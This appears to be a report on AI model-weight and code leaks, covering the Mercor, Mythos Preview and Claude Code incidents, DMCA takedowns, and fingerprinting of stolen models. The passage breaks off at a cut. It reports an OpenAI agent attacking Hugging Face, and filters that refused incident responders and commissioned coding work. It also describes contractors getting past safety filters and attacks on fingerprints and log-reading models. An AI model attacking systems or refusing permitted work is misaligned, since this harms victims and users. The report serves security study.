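Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services and that programmers download millions of times a day. The code collected credentials. Defenders removed it within hours, but Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that it wasn't clear how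 Lapsus$ got the data. It was also unconfirmed whether the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, as some accounts said.

An AI company in this position depends on its supplier's choice of free software, which it may not know about, so it can inspect its own code and still lose its plans. A cap on traffic from its own data centre would not have helped either, because the files were on Mercor's systems. If Mercor had capped its own outgoing traffic at 100 gigabytes a day, moving four terabytes out would have taken 40 days.

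The second incident involved people Anthropic had let in for another purpose. A few contractors at firms that label training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors did not take any weights or access customer data.

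Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the access, but its own monitoring had missed it for weeks. Controls on copying the weights did not detect it because the contractors used the model without copying them. The number of people involved in such work also makes vetting difficult. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did it over the previous year, and only their employers vetted them. Whatever share of the blame those firms deserve, Anthropic had given their platform a path to one of its most capable models.

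The third case involved no attacker. In March 2026, a default setting in the content management system that Anthropic uses to publish web pages made uploaded files public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that anyone could open nearly 3,000 internal documents. They included two drafts of a blog post about Mythos, identical except that one called the model Capybara. The drafts described the model as "far ahead" of all others in hacking ability and available at first only to a small group of customers. The leak didn't enable anyone to run Mythos, but an intelligence service that hadn't already heard could learn from it which company's weights were most worth stealing, and that most defenders would not have the model for some time.

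RAND's list covers suppliers and badly configured systems, but its levels measure how well a company protects its weights, so a company could reach level 4 and still publish its plans by accident.

### The cost of stronger security

Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. All of these measures slow research. Babel reports that when OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Researchers who can't talk freely may repeat each other's work or miss a useful idea, and this affects safety researchers as much as anyone.

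The clearest public figure for the effort involved comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security projects and set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The repairs are encouraging, but the number of issues raises concern about how secure those systems were before.

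Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. The six-week delay would use up about a quarter of that lead, so on competitive grounds alone it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a theft by about 25 percentage points. With a 12-month lead, the threshold falls to about 12 points. If the lead is only three months, as some comparisons with open-weight models suggest, it rises to nearly 50 points.

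These thresholds are demanding for a single model, but they are probably too high, because the restricted clusters will also protect later models and Anthropic is using part of the delay for alignment work unrelated to theft. More importantly, they leave out the harm a thief could do to everyone else, which a company has little commercial reason to count. Its US rivals are often only a few months behind, so it also loses some of its lead if it spends on security and they don't. These incentives are a good reason to take Neuberger's call for requirements seriously.

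Tighter access could also hinder outside scrutiny. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have access similar to that of employees, while RAND advises developers to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. These aims conflict only partly, because most evaluators need to run and question a model, not copy it. Anthropic's security plans already include research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and evaluators could use similar ones. Some studies of a model's inner workings require reading the weights, so the developer would have to bring the evaluators doing them inside the restricted cluster.

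## What can a developer still do after a leak?

A developer usually can't get leaked material back, but it can limit what the holder does with it. It first has to find out what leaked, because the later steps depend on that. This is easy after a packaging error, since the company can download and inspect its own package. After a break-in, investigators have to infer it from records of logins, opened files and outgoing traffic. If only 20 gigabytes left a site that holds a 1-terabyte model, the thief probably has code and documents but not the weights. If the records are missing, it is safer to assume that the intruder copied everything they could access.

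Investigators also need to preserve evidence before anyone repairs the machines. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies of the affected systems, including the model's weights, before containing the intrusion. Investigators should also keep the exact prompts and outputs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently next time.

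Copying evidence first is risky if the theft is still going on. In the ten minutes investigators might spend copying, a thief with an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second link could take 750 gigabytes, three quarters of a 1-terabyte model. Cutting the outgoing connection first is probably better, because it stops the loss but leaves the machines running, so investigators can still copy what is in memory. Somebody must have the authority to do this at any hour. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests making one incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, with engineers doing the work and lawyers advising.

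The developer then has to close the route the intruder used and replace credentials. It has to do both, because an intruder who is still inside can read the new passwords. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company fixed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If the flaw is in another company's software, the developer should report it privately to the supplier, as OpenAI (2026) did after the same incident.

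Replacing credentials can create work for customers too. The Russian site CNews reports that in May 2026 attackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and obtained credentials for some of the company's code repositories. OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates, which let a computer check that a program comes from the company. Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps, which would otherwise stop launching or receiving updates.

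If safety tooling has leaked, the developer can change the exposed thresholds the same day, but retraining a filter or writing new tests takes longer. In the meantime, it could add a second filter of a different design, which might catch wordings that get past the leaked one. It should also keep checking traffic against the old thresholds, because an account that suddenly starts staying just below one may belong to someone who has read the leak. The developer shouldn't count scores on leaked tests towards a release decision until it has replaced the questions.

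Customers are often most at risk, and they need a warning with instructions. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Regulators set reporting deadlines, but a customer with a stolen password may need the warning within hours.

After that, the developer has to watch for signs that someone is using the material. It can follow criminal forums for sale listings, log attempts to use cancelled credentials, and test suspicious AI services to see whether they are running its model.

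### What did the thieves take from Mistral?

Mistral's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to confirm a loss. On 11 and 12 May, criminals used a contaminated free software library to reach a Mistral developer's device and published harmful versions of the company's software kits. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), an advisory first published on 12 May, lists the versions. Mistral told users to stop using them, clean the affected systems, replace every secret those systems could reach and check their cloud logs. It closed its investigation on 14 May, having found no impact on its wider infrastructure. The advisory doesn't mention stolen repositories.

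The same month, TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, offered about 450 Mistral repositories for sale. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports a total size of about 5 gigabytes and a price of $25,000, which the group called negotiable. TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer and invited Mistral to buy the files itself. The group threatened to publish them for free if nobody bought them within a week.

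Mistral confirmed that the attackers had got into a code management system, but said they had reached only non-critical repositories and no customer data, hosted services or research environments. The names in the listing suggest more sensitive material. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that they refer to internal code for running and adjusting models, a chatbot security evaluation, and a 2025 request for proposals that seemed to involve the drug company Pfizer. Mistral's spokesperson said the attackers had also sent an extract with code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

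These accounts are compatible, because a repository's name doesn't show whether it holds current work or an abandoned experiment. But each side had a reason to slant its account. TeamPCP wanted a buyer, and Mistral wanted to reassure its customers, who had no way to check what "non-critical" meant.

On 17 September a new listing titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum. Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems (Baba Aissa, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, 2026). Amir noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) that the code on sale looked a lot like the code leaked in May, which would fit a resale.

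The age of the files could help show whether there was a second breach. If the seller had a file that Mistral wrote in July, somebody must have had access after the May theft. Old files wouldn't rule out a second breach, since a new intruder could copy those too. Sellers can also alter dates, so Mistral would need to compare the contents with its own archive. Outsiders can't do this, and if Mistral published the comparison, it would tell buyers which files were genuine. A company in this position may therefore have good reason to say little even when its denial is true.

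The low price makes the extortion demand harder to dismiss. Suppose a company expects publication to cost it $1 million. Paying $25,000 would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of publication by more than 2.5 percentage points. TeamPCP said it would delete the files if Mistral paid, according to CNews, but nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy. A company that pays still has to replace its credentials, repair exposed code and warn its customers, and it has shown other criminals that it pays. Refusing seems the better policy, though paying can make financial sense in a single case. A developer would be more tempted to pay for stolen weights, because publishing them could do far more harm, but the thief would also have more reason to keep a copy.

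### Hosted models and stolen copies

A developer has many ways to restrict a model that runs on its own servers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe measures that range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. In one scenario, the developer cuts the number of requests each customer can make per hour but exempts approved users such as emergency services. They say their proposals apply only while the developer controls access. The table compares these measures, and the option of patching the model, with the case of stolen weights.

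| Response | Model on the developer's servers | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Block users | Works at once, though they may open new accounts | The thief doesn't need an account |
| Limit requests | Slows large-scale misuse | Only the thief's hardware limits use |
| Filter outputs or remove features | Covers every customer | The thief can leave the filters out and restore the features |
| Forbid certain uses | The developer can monitor use and close accounts | The developer can't see the use |
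| Patch or retrain | Customers get the new version | The thief keeps the old one |
| Withdraw the model | Customers lose access | The copy still works |

Withdrawing a model after a theft could make things worse, because the thief would then have abilities that no customer had. Patching the hosted version is more useful, because attacks the thief tested on the stolen copy become less reliable as the hosted model changes.

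The Coalition for Secure AI's framework names model theft but has the same limitation. Its example of theft is someone reverse-engineering a chatbot to copy its behaviour, which is closer to distillation. It lists "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as a possible playbook, but none of its six worked playbooks covers stolen weights. The nearest one deals with the abuse of cloud credentials. Its containment measures include prompt filters, rate limits and a return to an earlier model, and its recovery phase is about restoring service, which a theft of weights may not have interrupted.

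A playbook for stolen weights would need to cover how much of the file was taken and in what form. A thief with 60% of the weights probably can't run the model without a lot of repair work, so it is worth stopping the copying even at a late stage. If the file was encrypted, the copy is useless as long as the key stays secret, so the developer should check every place that holds the key before doing anything else.

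If the thief has a working copy, the developer's main remaining advantage is that it has the same model and probably more computing power. It can use the model to look for flaws in common software that the thief is likely to find, and report them to the people who can fix them. It can also give trusted defenders early access to the model, which is less risky once an adversary has the weights. If copies appear in public, it can send takedown notices to the platforms that host them.

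### How can a developer recognise its stolen model?

Suppose a new company offers an AI service that behaves suspiciously like a developer's model. The developer can query the service but can't see its weights. A watermark, which is a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model, would help only if the developer had added it before the theft. A fingerprint relies on behaviour the model already has, so the developer can construct one afterwards from its own copy.

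In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make fingerprints from multiple-choice questions. For each question, they pick an answer the model is very unlikely to give, then search for a string of text that makes the model choose it when placed before the question. A copy of the model should often react to the string in the same way, while an unrelated model mostly shouldn't. The developer sends a set of these secret prompts to the suspect service and counts how often it gives the expected answer. Wu and colleagues used 20 prompts per model and got these average scores:

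| Protected model | The model itself | Models derived from it | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 43% | 16% |

This method had an average AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 for three older methods. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. The tests used small models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a frontier model.

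Twenty prompts are too few to support an accusation. A typical model derived from Llama 3 gives the expected answer to 9 of the 20 (45%). If an unrelated model has a 29% chance of doing so on each prompt, independently, it will reach 9 or more by luck about 9% of the time. With 200 prompts, it would almost never score 45% by luck.

A fingerprint match could mean that the other company trained its model on the developer's outputs, which is called distillation, rather than stole the weights. When Wu and colleagues trained a different model on 2,472 of Mistral 7B's answers, the fingerprint's AUC on that model rose from 0.31 to 0.88. Testing with more prompts wouldn't show how the other company got the model.

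*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a simpler test that needs no special strings. The test sends short random prompts to a suspect model and its suspected parent, and counts how often they produce the same next token. It then checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect does with several unrelated models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived from the suspected parent.

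Tests do somewhat better when the developer can inspect the suspect model's weights. *SELF* (2025), which compares mathematical properties of the weights, detected 97.9% of related models and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones on a benchmark of 65 models. One model it missed contained only a small share of the original weights.

Even that error rate is a problem for a broad search. Suppose a developer tested 1,000 services this accurately and one of them ran its stolen model. The developer would flag about ten innocent services along with the guilty one, so each match would have only about a 9% chance of being right. The chance is much higher if the developer already had good reason to suspect the service, for example because a former employee runs it. A match is therefore most useful as a reason to investigate, or to ask a court to order an inspection of the weights.

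A thief can also try to hide the model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Wu and colleagues' newer method held up better when they gave an attacker half of the secret prompts. Retraining removed the model's reaction to those prompts, but versions of the method that spread the string through the question still got the expected answer to at least 70% of the prompts the attacker didn't have. That is encouraging, though a thief may find an attack that Wu and colleagues didn't try.

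All these tests require access to the suspect model or its answers. A developer could use them to catch a company that sells a stolen model, but an intelligence service that uses one privately will not offer it for testing.

### Giving defenders access before an incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap, this one in the responders' tools. The company had logs of more than 17,000 events. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. A single analyst spending one minute on each action would need about seven working weeks to read them all.

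Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with frontier models on other companies' servers. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The analysis was possible because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse the requests, though that same lack of refusals makes the model dangerous when criminals use it.

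Programmes that give defenders fewer restrictions existed before the attack on Hugging Face, including OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the incident, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and by then Hugging Face had already contained the attack. Providers should therefore approve likely responders for these programmes in advance, including the specialist firms that smaller organisations call during an incident.

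Such approval is itself risky, because an account without the usual filters is valuable to a thief and the provider may not notice the misuse, as happened with the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview. A provider could reduce the danger by approving the organisation early but lifting the filters only once the organisation declares an incident. The filters would stay off for a fixed number of days, and the provider would closely log the account's activity.

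Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own infrastructure, which also keeps attack data and stolen credentials away from outsiders. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to an OpenAI model, it would have given evidence to the company responsible.

A security team should test its standby model on the logs of an old case before an emergency. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for reconstructing an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target AI tools that analyse evidence, for example by leaving instructions in a log for the model to read. The team should run the model in an isolated environment, and people should check its main conclusions against the original records.

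Frontier developers may need a standby model as much as anyone. During its own response, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer that has to shut off its best model during an investigation will need another it trusts, on machines the intruder hasn't reached.

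## What can hosting platforms take down?

A hosting platform can remove the copies of a leaked file on its own servers, often within hours, but not copies that people have downloaded or posted elsewhere. The best-documented example is the leak of Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, disabled thousands of repositories in about a day. Many of them contained no leaked code, and the leaked code remained easy to find.

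### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic publishes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It normally releases only a compressed, hard-to-read version of the program, but version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code back to the original. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Bun, which Anthropic used to build the package, produces source maps by default, and that Anthropic's list of files to exclude didn't cover them. The 59.8-megabyte file let anyone recover about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

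The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the file. A post on X linking to the code got more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026), and copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said staff had got a manual step wrong and that the company was automating more of the process. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

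The leak did not include model weights. Outsiders had already worked out much of how Claude Code operated, so Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) treats the company's plans for future features as the main new exposure. Readers also found a defence against distillation in the code. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* describes how the program adds fake tool descriptions to the model's instructions, so that a competitor who records the traffic trains on false data. Competitors who know about this defence can try to filter out the fake descriptions.

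### How one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

On the evening of the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository containing the code and about that repository's forks. A fork is a user's own copy of someone else's repository, which GitHub keeps linked to the original. Since 2014 GitHub has generally required copyright owners to check and list each fork because, as *A Better DMCA Process* explains, forks can differ from the original in important ways. But if a network has more than 100 linked repositories, GitHub may disable all of it if the owner swears to having reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most infringe to the same extent as the original.

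Anthropic made that statement, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. The leaked copy was in the same fork network as Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which people were free to fork. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one developer lost a fork containing only examples, documentation and instructions for the assistant. Another had edited only one set of instructions.

Anthropic soon cut its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. Cherny said the wider removal was unintentional. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the episode in detail, though its title is slightly wrong, because GitHub applied a single notice to 8,100 repositories.

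Only 97 of the 8,100 repositories, about 1.2%, were still on Anthropic's list. The rest may have included some leaked copies that Anthropic didn't identify, but this is still a poor result for a procedure that relies on a sworn statement. A random check would probably have caught the problem. Even if only 10% of the forks were lawful, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. GitHub could choose such a sample itself and make the claimant review it before disabling thousands of projects.

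GitHub had used the exception before, in March 2025, when it applied one notice from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories. It kept the exception after the Claude Code mistake. In November 2026 the maker of Wand, an app for modifying video games, complained about four files in a project that unlocked the app's paid features. Van der Sar, in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, reports that GitHub processed the complaint against the project's entire network. Those 102,000 repositories were more than twice the 47,228 that takedowns affected in all of 2025.

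### How notice and takedown works

The takedown procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. A platform isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement if it follows the law's rules on removing material. Since a single claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, platforms have a strong reason to comply. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sets out the steps.

1. The owner investigates, including whether the copy might be fair use, and sends a notice that identifies the original work and the infringing copy. The owner must declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swear that the notice is accurate.
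2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete. It doesn't decide whether the claim is right.
3. If the complaint covers only some files, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If it covers a whole repository, GitHub disables the repository without this delay.
4. The user can send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake.
5. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to show GitHub that it has started a lawsuit. Otherwise GitHub restores the material.

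A wrongly disabled project can therefore stay offline for about two weeks, unless the claimant withdraws the notice sooner. False claims carry penalties, but they mostly deter deliberate lies. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, a claimant risks prosecution for perjury and may owe damages for knowingly misrepresenting that something infringes. Anthropic's notice seems to have been careless, and the owners of the lawful forks would probably struggle to prove that it was knowingly false.

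Users rarely contest takedown notices. Of the more than 2,000 notices that GitHub received in 2024, claimants or users retracted or contested just 41, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Most notices may well be correct, but the procedure for contesting one is also intimidating. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, users must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, which makes them easier to sue. Someone who has posted leaked code is unlikely to take that risk.

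### Does copyright cover AI-written code and weights?

GitHub doesn't judge the merits of a takedown notice, so a developer can get material removed even if the copyright is doubtful. The doubt matters when somebody contests the notice. Claude Code's copyright may be doubtful because US copyright requires a human author, and Jenkins cites a report that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

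The courts haven't settled how much human involvement a work needs to qualify for copyright. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, discusses the case of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register a work with an AI as its author. The Copyright Office refused, the courts upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which concerns a work that a person produced with hundreds of prompts, could give a clearer answer.

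Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, argues that Anthropic's engineers may still own copyright in the choices they made in selecting, arranging and revising the AI's output. This copyright would be narrow, but it should be enough against exact copies of the entire program, since they include all the human contributions. Suing could still be difficult, because US owners normally have to register a work first, and the Copyright Office asks them to exclude substantial AI-generated parts. If a user had sent a counter-notice, Anthropic would have had about two weeks to register the code, explain what its engineers contributed and go to court.

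Copyright in weights is more doubtful. After LLaMA leaked, Meta (2023) told GitHub that it owned the exclusive rights in the model. Its notice named one repository for downloading LLaMA, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. No US court appears to have decided whether such a claim is valid, but the case against protection seems stronger. Copyright protects the way something is expressed and leaves its function to patents. Nobody chooses the individual weights, which a computer calculates. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the training data and methods, but those choices mainly affect what the model can do.

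Legal threats can work anyway, because a volunteer project has little to gain from becoming a test case in court. In May 2026 a project called Heretic, which makes a tool for removing models' safeguards, withdrew its modified versions of Meta's Llama models after Meta sent it a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

### Rewriting the leaked code

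Sigrid Jin, a developer in South Korea, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. Jin published the result, Claw-Code, within hours of the leak. Kilo reports that it collected 50,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, in about two hours. The aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026).

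Freire points out that translating a program into another programming language can infringe copyright if the translation copies protected expression, which sometimes includes the program's structure. Copying only the ideas behind the program, or what it does, is allowed. Ball's claim that copyright stops applying to code once someone changes the order of its operations is therefore probably too simple.

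Companies have traditionally separated ideas from expression with a clean-room rewrite. One group of programmers studies the original and describes what it does. A second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. It's unclear whether a rewrite by an AI tool can meet this standard, particularly if the tool has read the leaked code. Jenkins notes that Claw-Code's developers cite audits finding no Anthropic source code in it, but that nobody has tested this in court.

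Anthropic's narrow copyright would matter much more in a claim against Claw-Code than it does for exact copies. The company would have to show that Claw-Code took expression created by its engineers, not just Claude's work or a practical way of getting the job done. It also has a reason not to try, because its position on the leaked code is, as Ball observes, close to the opposite of one it took on pirated books. Before agreeing to settle with authors for about $1.5 billion, Anthropic had argued that downloading such books was acceptable if it then put them to a sufficiently new use. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April.

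AI companies could instead stop their tools from rewriting leaked code, but this may also block lawful work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports developers' complaints that Claude Code also rejected work that game owners had commissioned. A tool often can't verify whether a user owns the code, and users it refuses can switch to an open-weight model.

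### Copies that a notice doesn't reach

People moved some copies of Claude Code to Codeberg, a code host in Germany. The French report *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* notes that this put them beyond the direct reach of the DMCA. A developer can still complain to Codeberg's operator through European procedures for reporting illegal content, but it needs lawyers who know the local rules, and the copies stay up in the meantime.

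Files are harder to remove from decentralised systems such as torrents because no operator holds all the copies. A court might close a website that lists the links, but people who already have a link can still use it. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises this persistence as the attraction of its index of open models, although a torrent stops working if everyone stops sharing the file.

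Removing a very large model from the main hosting sites should reduce its spread much more than removing a small program does, because large files are harder to share. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second can send the Claude Code source map in 24 seconds, but would need about a week to send a model the size of Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes. Many users can share the uploading, but each needs a lot of storage, and few can run the model afterwards.

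### Can a published secret still be a trade secret?

A developer that doubts its copyright claim might use trade secret law, which protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. US law has no notice-and-takedown procedure for trade secrets, so the developer needs a court order or the platform's cooperation. It also has to act before the information becomes generally known.

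The leading example is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, appeared on the internet. The association that licensed the protection system sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted the program, claiming it revealed trade secrets. In January 2000 a California court ordered them to take it down. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that such an order could be compatible with free speech, but only if the information was a trade secret. In 2004 an appeals court cancelled the order because DeCSS had spread so widely before the association went to court that its contents were probably no longer secret.

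The appeals court also said that a brief or obscure publication online doesn't necessarily destroy a secret, so developers have good reason to send notices quickly even when they can't remove every copy. Anthropic's code, or at least the part people could read, had probably lost its secrecy within a day, given the millions of views and the number of copies. Mistral may be in a better position, because if the thieves sold its code to a single buyer, competitors in general still don't know what it contains.

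Keeping weights secret is valuable because it stops competitors from running the model. If every competitor can download the model, a court would probably treat the weights much as the appeals court treated DeCSS. The developer could still seek damages from whoever stole the weights, but it would struggle to stop later users who had no part in the theft.

### Malware that uses a leak as bait

Within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak, Trend Micro found, criminals were using its name and fake GitHub repositories to distribute two malicious programs to people looking for the source code. Vidar steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Some of the fake repositories appeared near the top of Google's search results. Other attackers registered npm packages with names similar to those needed to build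 the leaked program, according to Kilo.

Platforms can remove malware without deciding who owns the leaked code, but they still have to find it. Trend Micro identified 104 repositories created within a week of the leak that used related keywords, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Removing all 104 because of their names would have been crude. Removing the two was only a temporary fix, because the group behind them had been impersonating other software since February and opened new accounts whenever GitHub closed the old ones. A warning on searches for the leaked code might have protected more people.

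Leaked weights would make similarly good bait. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* describes a November 2026 scan of more than 3 million Hugging Face repositories that found malware in five models advertised as uncensored. One uploader hid the malware in the model file on 14 November but didn't add the means of running it until 26 November. A platform that scans files only when they are uploaded could miss an attack like this.

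### What each platform could do

Platforms see different stages of a leak, so it makes sense to ask different things of them.

| Platform | Most useful measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Hold a release that unexpectedly contains source maps or passwords until the publisher confirms it | People may already have installed earlier mistakes |
| Code host | Search for exact copies of the leaked files and disable the repositories that contain them | Small edits defeat an exact search |
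| Model hub | Block uploads that match stolen weights, and rescan models after updates | Converting a model to another format changes the file |
| Cloud provider | Suspend a customer that is running a stolen model | The provider usually doesn't know what its customers run |
| Social network | Remove links to malware and offers to sell stolen files | Reporters and researchers also need to discuss leaks |

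The registry's measure looks the most worthwhile because it could prevent the leak. Software can easily detect a 60-megabyte debugging file that wasn't in the previous version, and answering a confirmation message would take an honest publisher only a few seconds. GitHub has owned npm since 2020, so the same company ran the service where the Claude Code leak started and the one where most of the copying took place.

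GitHub could also have avoided disabling so many lawful forks by searching for exact copies of the leaked files. Git, the software GitHub is built on, labels each file with a code calculated from its contents, so identical files get identical labels. Searching for the leaked files' labels would have found the unedited copies and left most forks of the public repository alone. People could evade this search by changing every file slightly, but many users who copy a popular repository never edit it.

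Cloud providers have an unusual power to stop people using a stolen model after it has spread, because most people who wanted to run a model like Kimi K3 would have to rent the hardware. Routinely inspecting customers' data would be a serious intrusion, and companies with secrets of their own would object. A provider could instead investigate when a developer presents good evidence, such as a strong fingerprint match between its model and a public service running on the provider's machines.

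### Should dangerous weights have a separate removal route?

Copyright is a poor basis for removing a dangerous model because it depends on who owns the file, not on what the model can do. Model hubs already have broader rules. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. In October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions remained, and the company didn't explain the difference. In July it was hosting more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

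It's hard to say how many of those models Hugging Face should remove. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, argues that removing a model's refusals doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thinks mass distribution creates an extra risk. Both points are reasonable, and a special removal route designed to settle this argument would probably take down a lot of lawful research.

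Stolen weights from a closed model are an easier case because very few people outside the developer could have a lawful copy, and journalists can report on the theft without republishing the file. A takedown process that covered only these weights would avoid the dispute about open models. The developer would give the main hubs a hash of each stolen file, a short code that identifies exact copies without revealing the weights. The hubs could then block those copies at upload.

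Modified copies would need more care. If SELF, the weight-comparison test, kept its 1% false-positive rate across 3 million repositories, it would wrongly flag about 30,000 of them. A hub should have a person examine each match before removing anything. It could suspend downloads for a few days during the review, tell the uploader why, and restore access if the developer couldn't support its claim. Developers should also owe compensation for careless claims, because the DMCA's penalty for knowing falsehoods would not have helped the people whose forks GitHub disabled in April.

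The route would also need different rules for publishing takedown notices. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, including the addresses of the disputed repositories, so that the public can spot abuse. For dangerous weights, publishing those addresses could help people find copies still online. The hub could publish the developer's name and the reason for the removal immediately but withhold the addresses until the copies are gone.

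## Who must be told about a leak, and how soon?

If a thief copies a frontier developer's model weights, the developer usually doesn't have to tell any US safety authority unless someone dies or is injured as a result. It may still have to tell the European Union, and a company whose shares trade in the US may have to tell investors. A leak of source code or safety tooling often doesn't have to be reported at all. The deadlines mostly fall between three and 15 days, and the rules differ more in what they count as an incident.

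### California and New York

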